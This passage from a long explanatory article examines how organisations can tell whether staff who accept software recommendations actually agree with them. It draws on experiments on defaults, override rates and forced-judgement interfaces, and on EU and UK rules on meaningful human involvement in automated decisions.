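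The hospital could also try to reduce the number of default-followers and see whether they then accept or reject the recommendation. Goldin and Reck suggest changing something that affects how easily the default sways people but not what they want, such as time pressure or the complexity of the form. Suppose the hospital gives half its doctors more time, and in this group a₁ falls from 0.95 to 0.90 while a₀ rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Twenty doctors in 100 have stopped following the default. Fifteen of them now accept the recommendation whichever option is the default and 5 reject it, so 75% of these former default-followers agree with the software. That is well below the simple estimate of 92%, which suggests that the estimate was too high.

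The weakness of this approach is that a doctor may use the extra time to read the patient's record and change her mind about the dose, so the experiment would change her opinion as well as reveal it. A simpler form carries less of this risk than a longer deadline.

### Comparing a default with active choice

The most direct way to measure agreement is to show the same recommendation but leave the box empty. If 88% of the hospital's doctors type the recommended 250, then 88% agree with it. Of the 95 in every 100 who accept it when the box is already filled in, 7 would have chosen something else.

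That 7% of acceptances is much smaller than the 37% that depend on the default, but both figures can be right. If both are, 28 of the 35 default-followers would choose 250 mg for themselves but leave 500 mg in place if the hospital pre-filled it. Those 28 doctors agree with the software, but they would provide little protection if it began to pre-fill the wrong dose. A hospital will not discover this if it compares the 250 mg default only with an empty box.

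Active choice also provides a check on the formula. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ-donation experiment, 42% of people consented under opt-in and 82% under opt-out. If default-followers had the same preferences as everyone else, these rates would mean that 70% of people preferred to donate. But 79% consented when there was no default, which implies that about nine in ten default-followers preferred to donate. The formula underestimated agreement, though the small sample makes the size of the error uncertain.

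Even an empty box doesn't guarantee a considered answer. Goldin and Reck point out that researchers can read preferences directly from choices only in a setting where everyone picks what they most prefer, and that there is often little reason to think any observed setting is like that. A hurried doctor may type 250 because it is the only number on the screen. People can also keep choosing an old default out of habit, as the surgical residents in Memphis may have done.

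### When departing from a recommendation is costly

Emptying the box removes the default but leaves the recommendation, and people may have reasons to follow a recommendation they don't believe. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For example, a judge can jail a defendant before trial or release him and risk that he commits a crime.

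Let c₁ be the harm of jailing someone who would not have offended, and c₂ the harm of releasing someone who goes on to offend. A judge who cares only about these harms releases the defendant if she puts the chance of a crime at or below c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the limit is 50%.

A software recommendation to jail someone can affect a judge's decision in two ways. It may give her new information, in which case she is right to raise her estimate of the risk. But she may also expect extra trouble, Δ, if she releases someone against the recommendation and he offends. Her risk limit for release then falls to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ). If the extra trouble makes a failed release three times as bad for her, the limit is 25%. She will then jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 40% after considering the recommendation, even though she thinks release would be the better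 decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that ordinary loss aversion can have the same effect as an extra penalty from an audit or a newspaper, if the judge treats the recommended action as her reference point. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, her limit is one third.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge and the software each have a separate score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant will offend if the two scores add up to 1 or more, and the software recommends jail if its own score is above one half. With equal costs and no blame, the judge overrides 25% of the jail recommendations and makes 12.5 mistakes in every 100. With the threefold cost of a failed release, she overrides 12.5% and makes about 15.6 mistakes in every 100. Her decisions get worse because she acts less often on information that only she has.

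McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in their model, a larger penalty for departing from a recommendation never improves outcomes, and that giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none. They propose that software should sometimes withhold uncertain recommendations. But the model assumes that people interpret recommendations correctly, combine them sensibly with what they know, and share the organisation's goals. McLaughlin and Spiess concede that pressure to conform may help when people's goals differ from the organisation's.

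The paper also considers a fixed burden that people bear whenever they depart from a recommendation, whether or not they turn out to be right. The Home Office's explanation rule imposes a burden of this kind. Both this burden and fear of blame discourage overrides that people are unsure about. But a large enough burden will also stop a judge from releasing someone she knows to be harmless, while fear of blame won't, since nothing can go wrong. An organisation that finds its staff accepting obvious mistakes should therefore look first at how much work a rejection takes.

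This kind of caution can also distort the experiment with two defaults. Some of the doctors who change 500 to 250 may do so because they are afraid to ignore the software, but the calculation counts them as agreeing, so the lower limit of 60% could be too high.

### Other ways to test acceptance

Many organisations can't randomise their defaults, or don't want to. They have several other methods, which answer somewhat different questions.

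| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How many known mistakes reviewers reject | Real mistakes may be easier or harder to notice |
| Judgement recorded first | How often a recommendation changes someone's answer | Recording the answer makes people less likely to follow the recommendation |
| Unassisted comparison group | How recommendations change decisions and accuracy | It can't separate the default from the advice |
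| Decision times | Whether reviewers had time to read | It can't show what they thought |

**Planted errors.** A reviewer who rejects planted errors is evidently reading the cases, so it's more likely that she agrees with the recommendations she accepts. But accepting a planted error doesn't show that a reviewer isn't reading, because she may have examined it carefully and been fooled.

Planted errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers accept. Suppose reviewers reject 30 of 40 planted errors (75%) and override 5% of ordinary recommendations. If they catch real errors at the same rate, at most 6.7% of ordinary recommendations can be wrong, because catching 75% of those would account for every override. Reviewers would then miss at most 1.7 errors per 100 recommendations. But if real errors are subtler and reviewers catch only half as large a share (37.5%), up to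 13.3% of recommendations could be wrong, and reviewers could miss up to 8.3 errors per 100.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on how realistic the planted errors are. Detection rates can vary widely, as they did among the people who checked emissions figures in the study by Beck and colleagues. A hospital that plants errors in live orders also needs a reliable way to remove the ones its doctors miss.

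If people give their own answer before they see the recommendation, the organisation can tell who already agreed with it and who switched. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) used this method with 220 Americans recruited online. They looked at 50 blurred pictures and chose what each one showed from a list of 16 categories. An AI that was right 85% of the time then gave its answer, and they could switch to it or keep their own.

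In the control group, people switched to the AI's answer in 44% of rounds. They ended up with that answer in about 88% of rounds, so half of their acceptances had begun as disagreements. Someone reading a log of final answers would have seen an override rate of about 12% but not the switching. The switching was mostly sensible in this case, since people's first answers were right 47% of the time and their final answers 81%.

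Switching can be much rarer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them a recommendation changes the behaviour being measured. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which people followed recommendations less when they had to make a provisional judgement first than when they saw the recommendation from the start. A hospital that asks its doctors to write down a dose first may therefore raise the override rate it was trying to interpret. It may also overestimate disagreement, because doctors who wrote down a different dose but were then persuaded by the recommendation also agree with it.

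People often do what software recommends because they would have done it anyway, so a comparison group that doesn't see the recommendations can help show how much acceptance is agreement. American courts use a score called the Public Safety Assessment to recommend whether to release defendants before trial. *Man and machine* reports that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, yet made mistakes about as often as those who did not see them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data from a randomised trial of the same score and found that showing it to a judge had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

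A small overall effect can hide larger effects that cancel out. The 2020 analysis found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky.

A trial may also underestimate how much the software will influence decisions once an organisation uses it for every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to recommendations when she sees them in a larger share of her cases. If real judges behave this way, a trial that shows a judge recommendations in a random half of her cases will underestimate their influence when she sees them in every case. Experiments that switch defaults from case to case could have a similar problem.

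An unassisted group is particularly useful when a study includes wrong recommendations, because people also make mistakes without software. If assisted reviewers accept 10 of 30 wrong recommendations and unassisted reviewers get 8 of the same cases wrong, the software has added only 2 mistakes. The experiment on AI-drafted patient messages had no unassisted group.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) compared a court's decisions in Los Angeles debt cases with their own review of the same requests. A default judgment is a ruling for the person who sued when the other side doesn't respond. The court's attorneys must check that each claim meets the legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.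 The court had rejected none of the 92. Its staff had no AI to defer to, so a rejection rate of zero can result from an overloaded office as well as from trust in software.

In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each. Half worked alone. The others saw an AI's recommendation on whether the case met each requirement, with supporting quotations from the documents. The assisted students were right 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative improvement of 6%, and spent 26% less time on each requirement.

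Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting how often assisted students accepted a wrong AI recommendation on a point that unassisted students had judged correctly. They found some over-reliance, but the assisted students still caught most of the AI's mistakes. More often, the AI helped students avoid mistakes of their own. Overall, the students accepted more good advice than bad and benefited from it.

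The evidence on defects is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. The cases contained no violations of two of the seven requirements, and only six of a third. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, far more than the court's attorneys. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. This default could have affected the unassisted students more, since they were slower and may have missed some defects because they never reached the relevant questions.

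Even a perfect study of this kind measures the combined effect of the advice and the way the screen presents it. To isolate the default's effect, researchers would need a third group that saw the same advice with nothing filled in.

A very short decision time shows that a reviewer can't have read the whole case, but a longer one is little evidence of agreement. In Worledge and colleagues' study, assisted students were both faster and more accurate. In Almog's picture experiment, each extra ten seconds on a first answer was associated with a drop in accuracy of about two percentage points, probably because people spent longer on the pictures they couldn't make out.

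### More overrides and worse decisions

Almog's experiment shows why an organisation worried about rubber-stamping should find out which recommendations people are rejecting before it welcomes a rise in its override rate.

All 220 participants had to join a short video call at the end to find out whether they had won a $5 bonus. The bonus depended only on the accuracy of their final answer in a randomly chosen round. Half of them also learned in advance that the researcher on the call would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare them with the average participant. The researcher was a stranger, and the review had no effect on participants' pay.

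Those who expected the review switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often. Their override rate rose from about 12% to 16%, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. Almog estimates that in these additional overrides, they rejected AI answers that were right 85% of the time and kept their own, which were right about 25% of the time. They took no more time to decide whether to switch.

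Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found much the same among 449 freelance workers who hoped to be rehired at double the pay. A recruitment specialist rated the workers and was told to consider only how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI. When the specialist could also see how often the workers switched, they switched in 26.2% of rounds instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

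The extra overrides showed no sign of better judgement. Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by workers whose switching was private, which lowered their switching rate to the other group's. This reduced the AI's contribution to their accuracy from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4. The AI added 20.3 points in the other group, where workers had chosen for themselves which recommendations to reject.

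Almog explains this with a model that is almost the reverse of McLaughlin and Spiess's, because the penalty falls on people who accept. A worker who is 80% sure of her answer should switch to the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time. But if she expects switching to count against her as much as a 10-point loss of accuracy, she will switch only when she is at most 75% sure, so she keeps her own answer even though it is less likely to be right. Her fear may be justified, because when some of the workers later rated one another, they marked a colleague down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

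If a hospital published each doctor's override rate to encourage independent thinking, doctors would have a reason to reject some recommendations just to appear independent, and the hospital might take the higher rate as proof that they were paying attention.

Rejecting advice made these people less accurate because the AI was much better at the task than they were, but that isn't always the case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) evaluated the Public Safety Assessment in a randomised trial and found that never overriding the tool would have produced more mistakes than the judge made with or without its recommendations.

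## Interfaces that ask for a judgement before acceptance

An organisation whose staff accept too many bad recommendations can redesign the screen so that accepting takes more thought. It can remove the default, or ask people to judge the case before they accept. A hospital whose software recommends 250 mg of an antibiotic could do this in four ways.

| Design | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Active choice | Reads the recommendation beside an empty box, types a dose and signs |
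| Reasons for both answers | Accepts or rejects 250 mg, writes a sentence explaining why, and signs |
| Own answer first | Reads the patient's record, types a dose, sees the recommendation, keeps or changes her dose, and signs |
| Advice on request | Reads the record, clicks a button if she wants to see the recommendation, types a dose and signs |

Officials using the Home Office's IPIC tool have to write an explanation only when they reject its recommendation. If an interface requires a doctor to explain her decision whether she accepts or rejects a recommendation, she can't avoid the writing by agreeing.

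### Where the idea came from

Hospitals have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the same idea to AI advice. They compared interface designs that they grouped under the medical term "cognitive forcing functions". Other researchers had already tested some of these designs, such as delaying the advice.

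In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI recommended an ingredient and was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice chose the ingredient it recommended 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles raised the share of right answers on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right.

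Across all the questions, the obstacles made almost no difference, with 57% of answers right with them and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. The obstacles seem to have led people to reject some good advice as well as bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three obstacles, but found that they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

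Later research suggests that it matters what people have to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

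People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than those who did neither exercise. Doing both exercises didn't help either. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise in their abstract, but the evidence for it is weak. After they adjusted for differences among participants and tasks, people who did that exercise were less accurate than those who did neither.

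### Reasons for accepting and rejecting

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) obtained clearer results by asking students for reasons. Students in a data science course at an American university had up to 20 minutes to draft a short research proposal. A language model then wrote eight suggestions for improving each draft. Four were sound, and the researchers had told the model to put a flaw in each of the other four. Of the flawed suggestions, one cited an invented or misapplied theory, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

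All the students saw their eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned them to three versions of the next screen:

- 62 students chose whether to accept all the suggestions, reject all of them or accept some.
- 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, with no default.
- 64 students also decided on each suggestion separately, but had to write a brief reason every time.

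The main comparison covers the 129 students who decided on each suggestion separately.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Gap between sound and flawed | 16 points | 45 points |
| All suggestions rejected, as a share of the total | 27% | 37% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

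Students who had to give reasons were much better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions nearly tripled, but the override rate rose by only about ten percentage points, so a manager who looked only at the override rate would miss most of the improvement.

Giving reasons might even lower the override rate while improving decisions if fewer suggestions were flawed. If only 5 suggestions in 100 were flawed and students responded to each kind as they did in the experiment, those who gave no reasons would reject about 20% of suggestions and those who gave reasons about 16%. The rate would fall because students who gave reasons rejected fewer sound suggestions in the experiment, but that difference could be due to chance. If giving reasons has no effect on how people treat sound suggestions, it would raise the override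 rate by about one percentage point.

Requiring students to decide on each suggestion, without giving reasons, made little difference to how many accepted them all. Of the students who could accept every suggestion with one choice, 32.3% did so, compared with 30.8% of those who had to decide on each one. People who approve work in batches might therefore keep approving nearly everything if their employer made them click on each case.

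The accept-all version had a configuration error. Students who chose to accept some suggestions couldn't then select more than one, so Tao and colleagues used only their first choice of all, some or none. The comparison of students who accepted everything is still valid, but it can't show whether deciding on each suggestion separately helped the others choose better.

Many of the written reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable" and "worth adding". Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary".

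Students who correctly rejected the suggestion often did so for reasons other than its flaw. Twenty-four students rejected the invented or misapplied theory because it contradicted their proposal or seemed irrelevant, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 mentioned that the suggestion was factually wrong. Students who reject an invented theory because it contradicts their argument might well accept one that supports it.

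It is therefore unclear why asking for reasons worked. Writing takes time, which may have led students to reread the suggestions. Students may also have taken the request as a sign that some suggestions were bad, although general suspicion should have made them reject more of the sound ones too. The researchers propose testing this with another group that has to write something unrelated to the quality of the suggestions.

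The experiment took place in one course, and the work was ungraded. The researchers didn't check whether the revised proposals were better. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see, so the acceptance rates themselves are a poor guide to acceptance in ordinary use.

### The person's own answer first

Asking people for their own answer first gives them something to compare with the recommendation. It can also make them reluctant to change their minds, as Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Goes First?*. In their study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

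When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. Those who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's.

On the findings experts were most likely to agree on, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. The study was too small to establish differences of this size. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone scored 94%.

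The form itself also defaulted to "No" for every finding, so a radiologist could submit her own answer without having considered all 33. The form would have needed to start blank to get a real judgement on each one.

People may also abandon a good first answer when they see bad advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A supposed AI assessed two of the cases correctly and the third incorrectly.

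In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. But when the first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer. Just 10 of the group's 74 people ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt. Those 32 would appear in a log as overrides, although they had not corrected the mistake.

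In the two cases where the AI was correct, its advice helped. Of the people who had seen its assessment, 63% judged both defendants correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians also occasionally abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. Confidence may affect who switches. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people who had answered first. The odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after adjustment for whether the person and the AI were right. This resistance helps only if people are more confident when they have good reason to be.

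The person's answer can also influence the software's advice if the software sees it first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, told a language model to analyse each medical case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's reasoning can change an AI's advice for better or worse. A hospital that wants a second opinion should therefore get the software's recommendation before giving it the doctor's answer.

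A less demanding design would show people the evidence before the recommendation, without asking them to record an answer. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the order of information with 278 people who judged Amazon products. AI summaries of customer reviews had more influence when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had swayed them. These results may not apply to medicine, but a hospital could easily test whether doctors catch more errors when they see the blood test before the recommended dose.

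### Advice only on request

People who have to ask for advice may still ask almost every time, even though they could think about a case first and consult the software only when they are stuck. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were given six questions about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

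In one experiment, participants who were automatically shown an AI's answer declined to answer only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI. In a very similar experiment, participants had to ask for the AI's answer. They asked for it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions and declined to answer 2%, compared with 32% for people without AI. Making people ask therefore did almost nothing to prevent the drop in how often they declined to answer.

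When the advice appeared automatically, participants answered more questions but got only 7% right, compared with 27% for people without AI. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. With these incentives, participants declined 7% of the questions and got 14% right when the advice appeared automatically.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone who expects an AI to know about films has a reason to stop saying "I don't know", even if the AI then misleads her. The researchers acknowledge they haven't tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right.

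The button worked better in the meal experiment, perhaps because participants could see the food and form an opinion, whereas few people can work out a detail such as the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen. Advice on request may therefore help a doctor who knows the drug but do little for one who doesn't. Giving the latter a "can't tell" option won't necessarily help either, since every participant in the film experiments had one.

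### Time and annoyance

The extra steps vary a good deal in how long they take and how people feel about them.

| Design | Extra time | Annoyance |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | A click or a few keystrokes per decision | Probably slight for one dose, but greater for a long list |
| Reasons for both answers | About three minutes for eight suggestions | Students who copied the same reason may have found the task tedious |
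| Own answer first | No clear increase for radiologists, and about a minute per case for physicians | Radiologists found the AI less useful, but nearly all the physicians enjoyed using it |
| Advice on request | One click | Participants in the meal experiment rated the three obstacles, as a group, more complex than immediate advice |

The three-minute estimate comes from students who didn't accept every suggestion. Their median decision time was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them. Students who accepted all eight suggestions also took longer with reasons, but by less, with the median rising from 53 seconds to about two minutes.

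Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to take longer when they answered first, but both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did. That 57-second difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

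The drawbacks may be greater at work than in these experiments. A student who writes eight reasons once may take the task more seriously than a caseworker who writes eighty every day. The caseworker could also paste in the same sentence each time, in which case the step would delay decisions and prompt little thought.

### When a default is the better design

Whether the extra thought is worth the time depends largely on how often the software is wrong. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, giving reasons took about 22 seconds more per suggestion and reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. If both figures stayed the same as flaws became rarer, preventing each flawed acceptance would take much longer.

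| Flawed suggestions | Extra time for each flawed acceptance prevented |
|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 3 minutes |
| 5 in 100 | 31 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 hours |

Half an hour is very little time to spend preventing a fatal dose, but too much for a clumsy paragraph that someone can fix in two minutes. The true time could be longer than the table suggests, because people may be worse at noticing rare flaws.

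A default makes most sense when the advice is reliable and mistakes are easy to correct. Penn Medicine's generic-drug default met both conditions. Asking doctors to justify every generic prescription would have taken time from their patients and prevented few mistakes.

Even in harder decisions, people can do better if they see reliable advice early. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 70 physicians worked on difficult diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's assessment before answering scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Both groups did better than physicians without AI, who scored 75%. The AI alone did at least as well as either group.

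Scarce attention is another reason to use defaults. If each order took 22 seconds longer, a doctor who signs 100 orders a day would spend about 37 extra minutes signing them. She might make up that time by looking less carefully at the five orders that need real thought.

However, if a default works well now, people may not notice when its quality later falls. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that people who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well while merely complying.

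The hospital could pre-fill routine doses, but ask the doctor to enter a dose before seeing the software's when an error would be dangerous or the software is uncertain. It could also do this for a small random sample of routine orders. If her doses in that sample began to differ from the software's more often, the hospital would have a reason to check whether the pre-filled doses were still right.

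## When the law counts acceptance as a human decision

An organisation may have to show that its staff, not its software, made a decision. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK has special rules for "solely" automated decisions, and a click on "accept" doesn't necessarily take a decision out of that category. If the screen encourages people to accept recommendations without checking them, the organisation may have legal duties it didn't know about.

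The EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), it covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a benefit or an online loan. An organisation can leave such a decision to software only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Britain kept the rule after Brexit but relaxed it on 5 February 2026. British organisations can now automate most of these decisions if they tell people about them and let them respond, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

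European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, also warns that simply adding a person to the process is not enough.

### The British test

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, but the Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), let ministers specify by regulation which kinds of case do or don't count as having meaningful involvement.

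The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, gave its interpretation in draft guidance in March 2026. The test is in the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The ICO's audit toolkit, which includes *Human review*, gives more practical advice.

| | Draft guidance | Audit toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can change the decision and has discretion to do so | Reviewers are independent and can influence senior managers |
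| Time | The review comes before the decision takes effect | Reviewers have a manageable caseload and enough time |
| Information | The reviewer understands the system's logic and limits, and considers the data behind the decision | Reviewers have suitable training and qualifications |
| Overrides | The organisation records how the person was involved | The organisation logs overrides and the reasons for them |

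Neither document sets a minimum number of seconds per case or mentions pre-filled answers.

The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, said a final version was expected later in the year. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026, still describes the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice.

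According to the draft, a person has to meet the criteria in every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody reviews the cases left out of the sample. A hospital or insurer can use a random sample to find out how carefully its staff review recommendations, but doing so doesn't make the other decisions count as human.

Typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. The Polish job-centre clerks supplied two-thirds of the answers that determined a person's profile, but under the British draft they would also have had to assess the resulting profile for their involvement to count. An opt-out design would probably fail this test if a significant decision took effect because nobody opened the notice, though the draft doesn't discuss that case.

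### Hiring tools described as decision support

The ICO reported on automated hiring the same day it published the draft. More than 30 employers had spoken to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

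In one case study, a tool scores candidates as red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager makes the final click.

An override rate could hide this problem. Suppose the tool recommends accepting 40 green candidates and rejecting 100 red ones. The manager reads all 40 green applications and turns down 14, then rejects all the red candidates after a glance. She has overridden 10% of the recommendations, which looks like adequate oversight, but she was meaningfully involved in only 40 of the 140 decisions.

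The legal answer would be the same even if all the red scores were right, because the test concerns how the employer reached the decision, not whether it was a good one. An employer who trusts the tool can let it reject people automatically and provide the safeguards instead. Some employers may reasonably prefer this, because reading 100 red applications would take more than eight hours if each took five minutes.

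ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the report's executive summary, says more cautiously that many employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions, and stresses that the work was not an audit or investigation. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also differ from the rest. But the finding casts doubt on official figures based on organisations' descriptions of their own systems. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) says that 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. It attributes the low figure to the many systems that keep some human involvement, as the employers believed their hiring tools did.

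### Scores that someone else relies on

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that the banks decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo reports. A government paper published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, notes that this holds even when a person makes the final decision.

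The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. This comes close to using a low override rate as evidence that the outcome depended on the score. The finding doesn't show whether bank staff were careless.

The rate can't prove dependence by itself, though, because loan officers might have refused nearly all the same applicants without seeing the score.

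### Uber's reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court considered the staff's part in the decisions little more than symbolic, so Article 22 still applied.

In a separate case, decisions took effect without any prior review. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the regulator, Uber's software suspended drivers temporarily over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently when the low ratings continued.

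Uber has appealed, saying that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Even if Uber is right about the permanent ones, a driver loses income as soon as a temporary suspension starts. Someone who reviews it the next day can only shorten the loss, which is why the British draft requires the review to come first.

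### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and immigration, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), uses Article 14 to help explain what human involvement is for.

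Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, but it doesn't require them to do so. A system whose users never overrode it could comply if its recommendations were good and users could easily reject them. A system that hid the reject button would be hard to defend, even if determined users still found it.

The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so anyone relying on Article 14 should check the current timetable.

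### The complaint about design nudges

Privacy International wants the British regulator to take the interface into account. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes the case it filed on 18 August 2025 about IPIC, which recommends immigration cases for action, and the tool for reviewing electronic tagging. The group argues that "design nudges" and unclear guidance encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. For example, IPIC requires officials to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The group concludes that the Home Office "may in certain cases" be making solely automated decisions.

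Regulators have given some support to the idea that interface design matters. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, older guidance from the ICO, tells organisations to design interfaces that support human review. The Dutch regulator went further in its final guidance of July 2025, which calls for interfaces that prevent automation bias, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* quotes the regulator's view that a decision becomes more automated the more a person has to adapt to the algorithm.

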